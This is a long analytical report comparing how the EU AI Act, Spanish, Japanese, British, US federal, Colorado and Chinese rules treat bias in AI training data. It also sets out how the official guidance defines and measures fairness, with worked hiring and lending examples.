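The new duties will not apply to many existing systems for some time. If a hiring system is on the market before 2 December 2027, Article 10 will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling the same version, including to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

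### The European standards on bias and data sets

The Act relies on harmonised standards to turn its general terms into technical requirements. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes the reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Following a standard is voluntary, but it shifts the burden of proof to an authority that alleges a breach.

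The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, lists an English version dated November 2026 in its entry for the standard, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). The standard will cover bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from the design of the algorithm. A separate standard on the quality and governance of data sets was also a draft when Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, last revised its guide to Article 10 in December 2025.

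Other parts of the programme are late too. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the draft risk management standard had not yet reached the public enquiry, when national members and other interested parties can comment. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that delayed AI standards could skip the final vote if the enquiry went well. In that case, they will address enquiry comments only in the next version. If the bias standard takes this route, objections to its definition of bias could come too late to change the first edition, which providers would use when Article 10 starts to apply.

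### The Spanish guide

AESIA wrote its guide as part of a Spanish trial in which companies prepared for the AI Act under supervision. The guide is not binding and predates Article 4a, but it is far more detailed than the Act. It covers data handling from deciding what information a system needs, through collection, preparation and use, to deletion. Some steps depend on the project, but the agency considers bias analysis essential in every case.

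The analysis has three phases: finding the possible sources of bias, measuring the bias and deciding whether to treat it. The running example is a system that helps a company decide which employees to promote. In records of management posts from 1900 to 2000, nearly all the successful candidates would be men, so a system trained on those records might propose only men today. AESIA stresses that these data contain no errors and merely reflect an imbalance. It says that whether the company should correct the imbalance depends on the context and that there is no universal solution.

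The example omits the promotion rate for each sex. Suppose the records cover 950 men and 50 women, and the company promoted 190 of the men and 10 of the women. Men received 95% of the promotions, but the promotion rate was 20% for both sexes, so a model given only an employee's sex would score men and women equally. If the company had promoted only 2 of the women, their rate would be 4% and the model would score men higher. The imbalance AESIA describes is a reason to look further, but it does not by itself show that the labels are skewed. With only 50 women in the data, a more complex model could also make more mistakes about them.

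In another part of the example, the company's data scientists agree on criteria with the human resources department and then label which employees deserve promotion. They don't use past promotions as labels because that would copy old decisions. The people who assign the new labels may be biased too, so the guide's bias annex suggests checking samples of the labels or having several experts assess the same cases.

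That annex draws heavily on the ISO/IEC technical report that separates desired from unwanted bias. It lists sources of bias such as samples that miss part of the population, groups that refuse to answer surveys, missing values that developers fill in badly, and human tendencies like favouring one's own group. It also gives several fairness criteria with their formulas. According to the annex, a classifier could count as unbiased if its results for different groups differ by no more than a "sufficiently small delta". AESIA does not say how small the delta must be, or which criterion to use when the criteria conflict.

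The treatments for bias range from consulting the people a system will affect to reweighting data and using different decision thresholds for different groups. AESIA advises companies to set acceptance criteria in advance, including acceptable levels of bias, which fits the duty in Article 9 to define metrics before testing. AESIA does not discuss whether separate thresholds for men and women could be direct discrimination under EU law.

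In its guide, AESIA defines representativeness as the degree to which a sample reflects the target population, but the formula it suggests divides the number of relevant attributes in the sample by the number of all attributes in it. A data set consisting only of men could get a perfect score. The guide also states that providers must anonymise sensitive data even if this makes the search for bias less accurate, unless it would affect the search significantly. The word "significantly" does not appear in the article that the guide reprints, but it resembles the wording of the Commission's first draft of the Act from 2021. Under the adopted text, the test is whether providers could search for bias effectively using other data, which may be easier for them to pass.

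### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must describe the type and origin of the training data, how the developer selected, cleaned and filtered the data, and, where applicable, the methods used to detect identifiable biases. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. All developers, including those of open-source models, must also publish a summary of the training content.

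Annex XI requires developers to document their methods for detecting bias, but a developer could comply without showing that it had corrected any of the biases it found. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include harm to fundamental rights.

AESIA writes in its introduction that the data requirements also apply to certain general-purpose systems, but Article 10 mentions only high-risk ones. Article 10 covers a language model when a company builds it into a high-risk system, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. The company is then responsible for the tool's data sets. If these include the model's pretraining data, which the company has probably never seen, it could hardly examine them for bias without the model developer's help.

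### How much the Act leaves to providers

Article 10 leaves many terms undefined, such as "sufficiently representative" data and "appropriate" measures. The provider is the first to interpret them, and often the only one. According to the European Union, only the biometric systems in Annex III, such as facial recognition, can currently require an assessment by an outside body. Providers of hiring and credit systems assess their own compliance.

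The hiring example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the 200 applications went to two departments.

| | Men hired | Women hired | Share hired, men and women alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 45 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 60% |
| Accounts | 5 of 25 | 15 of 75 | 20% |
| Both departments | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | – |

A provider that compares the totals for men and women finds a gap of 20 percentage points, while a provider that compares them within each department finds no gap. Both have examined the same data for bias, and Article 10 contains no rule for deciding which comparison is right.

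Defenders of the Act can reply that discrimination law fills the gap. Under that law, the reason for the difference matters. The employer could probably justify it if the accounts department had fewer vacancies. But if recruiters steered women towards accounts, the comparison within departments would hide the discrimination. Once an applicant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. The AI Act also makes such cases easier to investigate, because national bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority.

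Courts usually decide discrimination cases one at a time, after the harm has occurred, and do not set a general limit that a developer could use beforehand. For loans and other services, EU directives prohibit discrimination based on sex and on racial or ethnic origin, but not on religion, age, disability or sexual orientation. Many national laws prohibit discrimination on those grounds too.

The other reply is that the standards will make the terms precise. *Standardised bias?*, an analysis of the European standards bodies' role, casts doubt on this, raising problems of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. The scope of the draft bias standard gives these doubts some support. As DIN describes it, the standard includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so companies would partly decide which bias is unwanted. They could not use their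 specification to permit illegal discrimination, since the law applies regardless. A standard that made them write down and test their choices would also at least let an authority challenge those choices.

The Commission can issue guidelines on how to apply Article 10. Providers will need them most for biases outside the established categories of discrimination law. A credit model might, for example, reject people from poor neighbourhoods more often than their repayment records justify. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on social origin or property, so this bias could harm a fundamental right within the meaning of clause (f). But the directives on discrimination do not cover it, and a provider would have little case law to consult.

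## Do governments agree on which bias should be removed?

Japan's guidelines and the EU's AI Act mainly concern bias that puts people at an unjustified or illegal disadvantage. The US federal government instead wants the language models it buys to be free of ideological bias, while Colorado relies on its existing discrimination laws. China limits the share of training material that contains prohibited content, including discriminatory statements.

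| Rule | Bias that counts | Where it counts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal order and memorandum | Distorted facts and hidden partisan or ideological judgments | Language models that federal agencies buy | Applies to new contracts since December 2025; the memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Discrimination that other laws already prohibit | Decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters | Starts on 1 January 2027 and replaces a stricter law from 2024 |
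| China's generative AI measures | Discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, sex and age | Design, choice of training data, training and service | In force since August 2023 |
| China's national standard | Discriminatory statements, among other prohibited content | Training data and outputs of generative AI services for the public | In effect since 1 November 2025 |

All these governments object to treating people worse because of their ethnicity or sex. They disagree about unequal patterns that nobody intended, and about whether correcting such a pattern removes a bias or introduces one.

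### Ideological bias in US federal purchasing

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

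Trump justified the order by saying that Americans will need reliable answers from AI because they will use it to learn and get information, and that ideology built into a model can make its answers less accurate. The order defines DEI broadly to include discrimination by race or sex, suppression or distortion of facts about either, "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. The order's examples include a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when people asked for pictures of them, and another that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races.

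In these examples, the bias comes from developers' corrections to a model, whereas the Japanese and European rules mostly address what a model picks up from its data. The ban on building judgments into a model covers only intentional acts. If a model picked up a partisan slant by accident from web text, an agency would have to rely on the more general requirements of neutrality and truthfulness.

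The White House's budget office told agencies how to apply the order on 11 December 2025. Its director, Russell Vought, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training process, the known risks and the test results
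- guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that needs more assurance can ask what the developer did during pretraining and post-training that affects accuracy. It can also ask for the standing instructions given to the model, the types of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. Vought's optional questions also cover training done outside the United States and any changes made to comply with the rules of governments other than the federal government. A developer that had adjusted a model for the EU, China or Colorado might therefore have to disclose that to a federal customer. Vought does not call such changes biased, but an agency could examine them for bias.

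Neither text requires vendors to open their training data to inspection or sets a score that a neutral model must reach. This is deliberate, since Trump told the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive and to let vendors comply by disclosing documents. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and may have to pay for taking the model out of service. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and the Department of Energy (2026) covered the principles in purchasing guidance that May.

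The main requirements apply to language models, so they would not cover pictures of Vikings. For image generators and other generative AI, Vought asks agencies to use the guidance "where practicable".

People disagree about what is ideological. Trump's order treats systemic racism and unconscious bias as DEI concepts, but NIST, a federal agency, counts systemic bias and implicit human bias among the sources of bias in AI. If a user asks why a firm hires fewer women and the model mentions the firm's recruitment network, the answer is consistent with NIST's account, but an official might read it as an ideological judgment. The two principles can also conflict, because a truthful answer may look partisan when the evidence on a disputed question favours one party's position.

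The order's defenders can reply that the government is acting only as a customer. Trump writes that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market, and the order lets vendors keep their judgments in a model if users can see them. But developers often sell the same model to many customers, so a condition set by one large buyer can affect the model everyone else gets.

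### Colorado's move from prevention to disclosure

Colorado's first AI law was closer to the European approach. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. They would also have had to document how they checked their data sources for possible biases and what they did about them. This duty to act beforehand was new, but the law did not prohibit any new kind of discrimination. It defined "algorithmic discrimination" as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as age, disability, race, religion or sex.

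The law never took full effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026, and the federal government joined the case two weeks later. In its complaint, xAI (2026) argued that the law violated free speech by trying to embed "the State's preferred views" in AI systems. It also argued that terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" and "reasonable care" were too vague to follow, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

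The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, and by exempting systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* reports the reasoning behind the objection to the disparate impact requirement, which is that in hiring or student admissions, an algorithm that becomes more favourable to one group must become less favourable to another.

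This argument depends on why the hiring rates differed. In the hiring example, the firm filled 80 posts by hiring 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. If a developer gave both groups the same rate, the firm would hire 40 men and 40 women, and ten men would lose a post. The Justice Department would count this as a disadvantage for men. But if the rates differed because recruiters preferred men, then men got those ten posts through discrimination, and the same correction would remove only an unfair advantage.

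State officials also worried about the law's effects on innovation and competition, according to CFO Dive, and Governor Jared Polis was among those who wanted to revisit it. The law was due to start on 30 June 2026, but Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. A court had already shielded companies from penalties until two weeks after its decision on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The lawsuit was still open on 1 June, when Gibson (2026) summarised it in *xAI v. Weiser*.

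The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks | None beyond existing law |
| Information about training data | Type of data, how the developer examined possible biases, and how it mitigated them | Categories of data, as far as the developer knows them |
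| Information about risks | Known or foreseeable risks of discrimination | Known limitations, including known risks |
| Exemption for increasing diversity | Yes | No |

The legislators now emphasise giving people meaningful and understandable information about decisions that affect them. From 2027, a company that uses such technology to turn someone down must explain the technology's role within 30 days. The person can ask the company to correct wrong personal data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision.

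A developer can still be liable if its system contributes to illegal discrimination. Under the new law, courts divide the fault between the developer and the company that used the system. The developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own part in the discrimination to the other. The attorney general enforces the disclosure duties and must usually give companies 60 days to correct a violation before taking action.

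*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy organisation EPIC, makes the opposite objection to xAI's. It complains that the new law drops important safety and testing requirements, including the duty of care and the risk management programmes. This could discourage developers from testing for bias caused by training data. A developer that tests its hiring model and finds a gap of 20 percentage points between men and women probably has to disclose the gap as a known risk, but a developer that never runs the test has no such risk to disclose. The threat of a discrimination suit is still a reason to test, although the law does not entitle rejected applicants to see other applicants' results.

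### China's limits on discriminatory content

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires effective measures to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health. This duty explicitly covers the choice of training data, along with algorithm design, model training and the service itself. Article 7 requires providers to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. The Measures' stated aims are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect people's lawful rights.

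The measures contain no numbers, but a national standard supplies them. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* links the content rules in the draft standard to Articles 4 and 7 of the measures. The final version is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). This standard (GB/T 45654-2025) is recommended rather than mandatory, but it supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion, so a provider that ignores it may have trouble getting a service approved.

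The standard concerns "illegal and unhealthy information", which covers 29 types of content. Eight are political or general prohibitions, such as incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism, and pornography. Another twelve concern business violations and violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The remaining nine are discrimination based on:

- ethnicity
- beliefs
- nationality
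- regional origin
- gender
- age
- occupation
- health
- other characteristics

Providers check for all 29 types together, in several steps.

| Step | Material checked | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | A random sample from each source, such as a website or an open data set | Do not collect from the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy |
| After collection | A random sample of the data collected from each source | Do not train on the source's data if the share exceeds 5% |
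| Before training | All the data, using keywords, classification models or manual spot checks, for example | Remove the illegal and unhealthy information |
| Manual assessment | At least 4,000 random items each of text, images, audio and video, where used | At least 96% must be acceptable |
| Technical assessment | At least 10% of the data of each type, using keywords or classification models, for example | At least 98% must be acceptable |

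The manual assessment allows at most 160 unacceptable items in a sample of 4,000, or 4%. It is fairly reliable at rejecting data sets slightly over that limit. If 5% of a large data set were unacceptable, a sample would contain 200 such items on average, with a standard deviation of √(4,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 14, and the data set would pass only about twice in a thousand assessments.

Although the percentage is precise, the standard names the grounds of discrimination without saying when a statement about, for example, older workers becomes discriminatory, so two careful reviewers could count differently. The standard also sets no separate limit for discrimination, so all 160 items could be sexist. Providers' keyword lists must include at least 200 terms for each of the eight political and general prohibitions, but only 100 for each type of discrimination.

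The percentages apply only to single items, which is a larger limitation. A model could learn a stereotype from a collection of stories in which every nurse is a woman and every surgeon is a man, even though a reviewer might not reject a single sentence in it. The standard's requirements for diverse data could help, but they mostly mean using several sources for each language and type of data. Separate tests also check a model's outputs for discriminatory content, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all listed risks. A provider cannot pass by having the model avoid these subjects, because another test checks that it answers ordinary questions about topics such as gender, age, occupation and health.

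Critics object that these rules group discrimination with political criticism. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft companion standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024). According to CSET, the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. Under the final standard for services, too, a filter that removes insults against an ethnic minority could also remove a report on official mistreatment of that minority, if a reviewer decides that the report undermines national unity. In the introduction to its translation of the final standard, CSET also doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid releases in the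 Chinese AI industry.

### One change to the data under different rules

Suppose a developer has 1,000 short texts about engineers for training a language model. Of these, 850 are about men and 150 (15%) are about women, but women make up 25% of the country's engineers. The developer could add 133 texts about women to raise their share to 25%, or 700 to raise it to 50%.

Japan's guidance encourages developers to adjust the gender ratio to a system's purpose, so either addition could be suitable. Under the EU's AI Act, either could count as mitigation if the model became part of a high-risk system and the imbalance was likely to lead to illegal discrimination. In China, both would increase the diversity of the data, and the percentage limits would not be a problem as long as the new texts contained no prohibited content.

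Under the US federal rules, the size of the addition matters. Adding 133 texts corrects a factual error, which fits truth-seeking. If the developer adds 700, users might get the false answer that half of all engineers are women. A request for a story about an engineer has no factually correct answer, but making the engineer a woman half the time may still count as "manipulation of racial or sexual representation". The developer could argue that variety in fiction is not an ideological judgment, or disclose the choice to users. If it added nothing, the model's answers would understate the number of women engineers, but the developer would not have intentionally built in any judgment.

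Colorado's law has no rule about the mix of texts. The law becomes relevant if, for instance, a company uses the model to rank applications for engineering jobs. Even then, adding the texts would be no defence if the ranking illegally disadvantaged women, and leaving them out would not by itself be a violation.

A developer selling the same model everywhere could add the 133 texts and record the source of the 25%, which would probably be acceptable under all these rules. This works because employment statistics provide a figure to aim for, but they do not show how often a story should describe a woman as ambitious or a man as gentle.

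## How do the guidelines define fairness?

Definitions of fairness in official guidance range from general phrases about justified treatment, which people must interpret using their own judgment, to formulas that can be calculated in a spreadsheet. A developer can test a system for fairness only if the definition is exact enough for two people with the same data to reach the same answer. The formulas are exact enough, but there are several, and the Japanese, British and international guidance mostly leaves the choice to the developer.

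### Unfair bias as unjustified disadvantage

Japan's ministries added a definition of "unfair bias" to the *AI Guidelines for Business* in version 1.1, published on 28 March 2025. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune words the definition in English as bias that causes unreasonable disadvantages to particular individuals or groups and "cannot be reasonably justified".

Under this definition, a developer can measure whether a particular group is disadvantaged, as with the gap of 20 percentage points in the hiring example, but no calculation can show whether the disadvantage is justified.

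In the ministries' own translation, an unfair difference is one that lacks a rational explanation. An explanation is easier to find than a justification. For example, "the recruiters preferred men" fully explains a hiring gap between men and women but doesn't justify it. The definition therefore makes sense only if "rational explanation" means a good reason for the difference, not just its cause.

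The definition leaves open what counts as a good reason. A firm might argue that its model is justified because it predicts accurately. By that standard, any real pattern in the records would be acceptable, including the effects of past prejudice, and only mistakes would be unfair. A stricter standard would require a reason related to the job, such as a qualification that more of the men had. EU law on indirect discrimination also requires the employer's rule to be necessary. If new staff could learn the skill in a week, requiring the qualification would be related to the job but probably not necessary.

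The business itself is the first to judge whether its explanation is adequate. According to Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, version 1.1 of the guidelines describes it as desirable for businesses to respond, as far as necessary and reasonable, to inquiries from people adversely affected by an AI system's evaluations or decisions. A rejected applicant can therefore ask for the reason, but the guidelines don't assign anyone to decide whether that reason is good enough. A court could decide that only if the applicant had a claim under some other law.

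Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) start with a moral definition in *AI Fairness in Practice*, an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants. They note that "fairness" has dozens of meanings in English and is notoriously hard to translate, but they find considerable agreement that equality and non-discrimination are at its core. They define fairness as a duty to treat others as moral equals. Unlike the Japanese definition, this one explains why an unjustified disadvantage is wrong. However, two people who accept it can still disagree about whether the hiring gap violates it.

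The workbook also contains a procedural requirement that is easy to test. A system must apply its rules uniformly to everyone, and the people running it should be able to reproduce any output from the same inputs. This rules out secret exceptions but little else, since a model that consistently rejected every woman would pass.

### The criteria in Japan's 2019 guidance

Japan published more exact definitions of fairness in *ＡＩ利活用原則の各論点に対する詳説* (2019), six years before it defined unfair bias. ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議, an expert conference under the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, wrote this detailed guidance for businesses that use AI or offer AI services. It warns them that fairness has several criteria, some for groups and some for individuals.

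The experts also suggest that a business first name the attributes that should not influence the result, such as sex in a hiring system, then define fairness for those attributes and build that definition into the learning algorithm as a constraint. They add that the constraint may affect accuracy.

Their list of possible meanings of fairness contains unawareness, demographic parity, equalised odds and two versions of individual fairness. It leaves out predictive parity, which Leslie and colleagues include as "positive predictive value parity".

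In the formulas below, A is a person's group, X stands for their other features, Y is the recorded outcome and Ŷ is the model's prediction. In hiring, for example, Y = 1 means the firm hired the applicant and Ŷ = 1 means the model recommends them. P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a) is the share of group a that the model recommends.

| Criterion | In words | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | The model does not use the protected attribute as an input | Ŷ = f(X), where X does not include A |
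| Demographic parity | Groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a) is the same for every group a |
| Equalised odds | Groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every a, and so is P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A = a) |
| Predictive parity | A favourable prediction is correct equally often in each group | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, A = a) is the same for every a |
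| Individual fairness | People who are alike in relevant respects receive similar decisions | \|s(i) − s(j)\| ≤ d(i, j), where s is a person's score and d measures how different two people are |

The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model correctly identifies. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly identifies as having it.

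The hiring table contains only the firm's decisions, so most of these criteria also require a model's recommendations. Suppose a model recommends 50 men and 30 women, the same numbers the firm hired, but not all the same people.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, out of all applicants | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Recommended, out of those the firm hired (true positive rate) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
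| Recommended, out of those the firm rejected (false positive rate) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |
| Hired by the firm, out of those the model recommended | 40 of 50 (80%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |

The first row shows that the model fails demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Demographic parity does not depend on the recorded outcome, so a developer who distrusts the records can still use it.

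The model also fails equalised odds. It misses 40% of the women the firm hired but only 20% of the men, and its false positive rates differ slightly too. It fails predictive parity as well (last row), because its recommendations match the firm's decisions less often for women.

Equalised odds and predictive parity both assume that the labels are correct. A model that repeated every one of the firm's decisions would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% for both sexes, and all its recommendations would count as correct. It would therefore satisfy both criteria while recommending 50% of men and 30% of women, even if the recruiters' prejudice had caused that difference.

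Unawareness is the easiest criterion to check, because the developer only has to look at the list of inputs. It is also weak, since the model whose only input was whether applicants played football satisfied it and still gave men higher scores on average.

Individual fairness depends on what makes two people alike. The first version in the 2019 guidance requires the same prediction for people who match in everything except the protected attribute. Any model that ignores the attribute and gives the same prediction for the same inputs meets this requirement, so this version adds nothing to unawareness. The second version requires similar predictions for people with similar attributes. Suppose one applicant has worked for five years and another has worked for four and spent a year on parental leave. The developer has to decide how similar they are before anyone can test whether their scores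 are similar enough, and that decision involves a view of what is fair.

### Two official mistakes about equalised odds

The 2019 guidance gives two incompatible accounts of equalised odds. In the main list, the rate of errors must not depend on the protected attribute, which broadly agrees with the standard definition. A footnote then applies the criterion to hiring, and there the experts of the ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ask for something else. The model's predicted hiring rates for men and women should match the actual rates in the data. As a formula, this is

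P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a) = P(Y = 1 ∣ A = a) for every group a.

The model in the table meets this condition exactly, with rates of 50% and 30%, but fails the standard test. Conversely, if the model had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% for women as well as men, it would satisfy equalised odds but break the footnote's rule. It would recommend 24 of the women the firm hired and 14 of those it rejected, or 38% of all women.

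A business that relied on the footnote would preserve the old gap between men and women while believing it had met a recognised fairness criterion.

The ICO made a different mistake in its guidance of March 2023. It says that equality of opportunity for loans requires people who will repay to have the same chance of a correct prediction, whatever their group. It then describes equalised odds as stricter because people who will repay must also have the same chance of being wrongly predicted to default, but the first requirement already guarantees this.

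The second condition in the ICO's example of equalised odds follows from the first. If the model correctly predicts repayment for 90% of the men and 90% of the women who will repay, it must wrongly predict default for the other 10% of each. Equalised odds is stricter because it also sets a condition on the people who will default, which the ICO's example omits. A lender could approve 40% of the men who will default and only 10% of the women who will, and still pass the test as the ICO describes it.

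Leslie and colleagues define equalised odds correctly, in a workbook that the ICO helped to review. The mistakes in the other two documents are easy to fix, but they show why naming a criterion is not enough. A developer who reports only that a model "satisfies equalised odds" could mean any of three different tests, so the report should include the formula.

### How developers should choose

The technical report on bias from ISO/IEC (2021), which the Spanish guide draws on, has separate clauses on equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality, and another on other metrics. Equality of opportunity normally means equal true positive rates and predictive equality means equal false positive rates, so together they make up equalised odds. CEN-CENELEC adopted the report into Europe's standards catalogue as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023).

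The ICO says developers should choose a fairness metric that suits the context, their objectives and what the distribution of outcomes ought to reflect. That distribution need not always be equal. The ICO notes, for example, that it may be better to give more aid to those who need it most. The terms of a decision can matter as well as the approval rate, since a lender that approves vulnerable people on punitive terms has not treated them fairly.

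The ICO also warns that no metric can show by itself that a system is fair. Its example is a private company that uses live facial recognition in a public place and processes the data of thousands of people a day without the necessary safeguards. Equal accuracy for every group would not make this lawful or fair.

Leslie and colleagues define six fairness metrics and ask project teams to choose among them according to how the system will be used, within the limits of equality, data protection and human rights law. One of the six, counterfactual fairness, is missing from the other lists. It requires a decision about a person to be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to another group. Testing this requires a theory of what else would have been different. For example, if a woman had been a man, she might have studied another subject, and the records cannot show whether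 she would have.

A case study in the workbook shows why the use matters. A hospital model predicts which patients will need emergency readmission within 30 days, to help doctors decide whom to discharge. Poorer patients tend to have shorter medical records because they have had less access to care, so the model scores them as lower risk, and they are more likely to go home too soon. The team did not compare the model's performance between groups before using it.

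Equal true positive rates would be a sensible test here, because the worst error is to miss a patient who is still in danger. Demographic parity would be a bad test, because if poorer patients really are more often at risk, the model should flag a larger share of them.

The workbook recommends that people from several disciplines make the choice together. This is good advice, but two teams that follow it could still make different choices.

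### Questions to settle before choosing a formula

The most detailed method comes from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body. The fourth edition of its guideline on machine learning quality, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン 第 4 版* (2023), states that a requirement that a system "be fair" is often too vague to act on. Developers can build a fair system only once they have defined fairness for that system precisely enough to express it as a formula.

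AIST illustrates the problem by giving three ways to measure equality between men and women in hiring. A firm could hire equal numbers of each, match their shares of the labour force, or hire the same proportion of applicants from each group. If 150 men and 50 women apply for 80 jobs, and women make up 45% of the labour force, the firm would hire 40, 36 or 20 women, respectively.

| Measure | Men hired | Women hired |
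|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 40 | 40 |
| Same shares as in the labour force | 44 | 36 |
| Same hiring rate among applicants | 60 | 20 |

A developer could call each of these results equal. The number of women hired under one measure is twice the number under another.

AIST sets three levels of fairness requirement. The highest applies when law or social guidelines require equal treatment, or when a system handles personal data and its output directly affects people's rights. A hiring model would normally fall under this level. The lowest level covers systems with no fairness requirement, including some for which equal performance would be harmful. For example, if software that detects mechanical damage gets better at finding one kind of damage, developers should not make it worse at that kind to match the others.

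At the two higher levels, before they build anything, developers should name the attributes that need protection and, if possible, the information that the system may use even though those attributes influence it. At this stage, they should also try to describe the ideal quality that the decision is meant to be based on, even if nobody can observe it.

AIST uses a university entrance examination to show why this last step matters. If giving everyone the same questions is a fair opportunity, the quality that matters is how well applicants answer them, and the score may measure this well. But if the quality that matters is academic potential, the university may need to adjust the score, because it also reflects earlier disadvantages in education. In the hiring example, the ideal quality might be the ability to do the job, which the label "hired" may measure badly.

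The developers then decide whether the protected attribute calls for equal treatment or for results that follow a set distribution. If the data come from a society where discrimination exists, they must also decide whether the system should remove that discrimination as far as possible, may leave some of it, or has to reproduce it. Finally, they decide which corrections to the data or the model are allowed, and whether to stop development if none of them works.

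The answers to these questions rule out some criteria but do not select one. A developer who wants to remove the effects of past prejudice, for example, cannot rely on equalised odds measured against prejudiced labels. AIST also warns that unawareness sometimes fails, because developers may need the protected attribute to make the result fair. This method of choosing criteria works best for group fairness. AIST considers general measures of individual fairness hard to define and expects developers to find a solution for each system.

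### Limits and written reasons

Two groups almost never have exactly the same rates, so to test a fairness criterion the developer also needs to set a limit on the difference. ISO/IEC (2024), in a technical specification on treating unwanted bias, comes closest to requiring such a limit. An organisation must set tolerances for how correct the system's results are before it evaluates the system, and must justify its acceptance criteria in writing. The criteria must be testable, and those that concern outputs must be quantitative. One of the specification's examples is a maximum false positive rate.

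If correctness differs between groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why. This resembles Japan's demand for a rational explanation, but here the organisation must first measure the difference and then explain it to others. It must also declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and those stakeholders must say whether they are satisfied with how the system works. The organisation still identifies the stakeholders, so a firm could consult its managers more readily than its rejected applicants.

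The specification makes it harder for a developer to choose a convenient standard after seeing the results. In the hiring example, a developer might promise that the true positive rates will differ by no more than 10 percentage points. The model above, with rates of 80% and 60%, would fail. Without the promise, the developer could instead cite the model's false positive rates, which differ by only 3 points.

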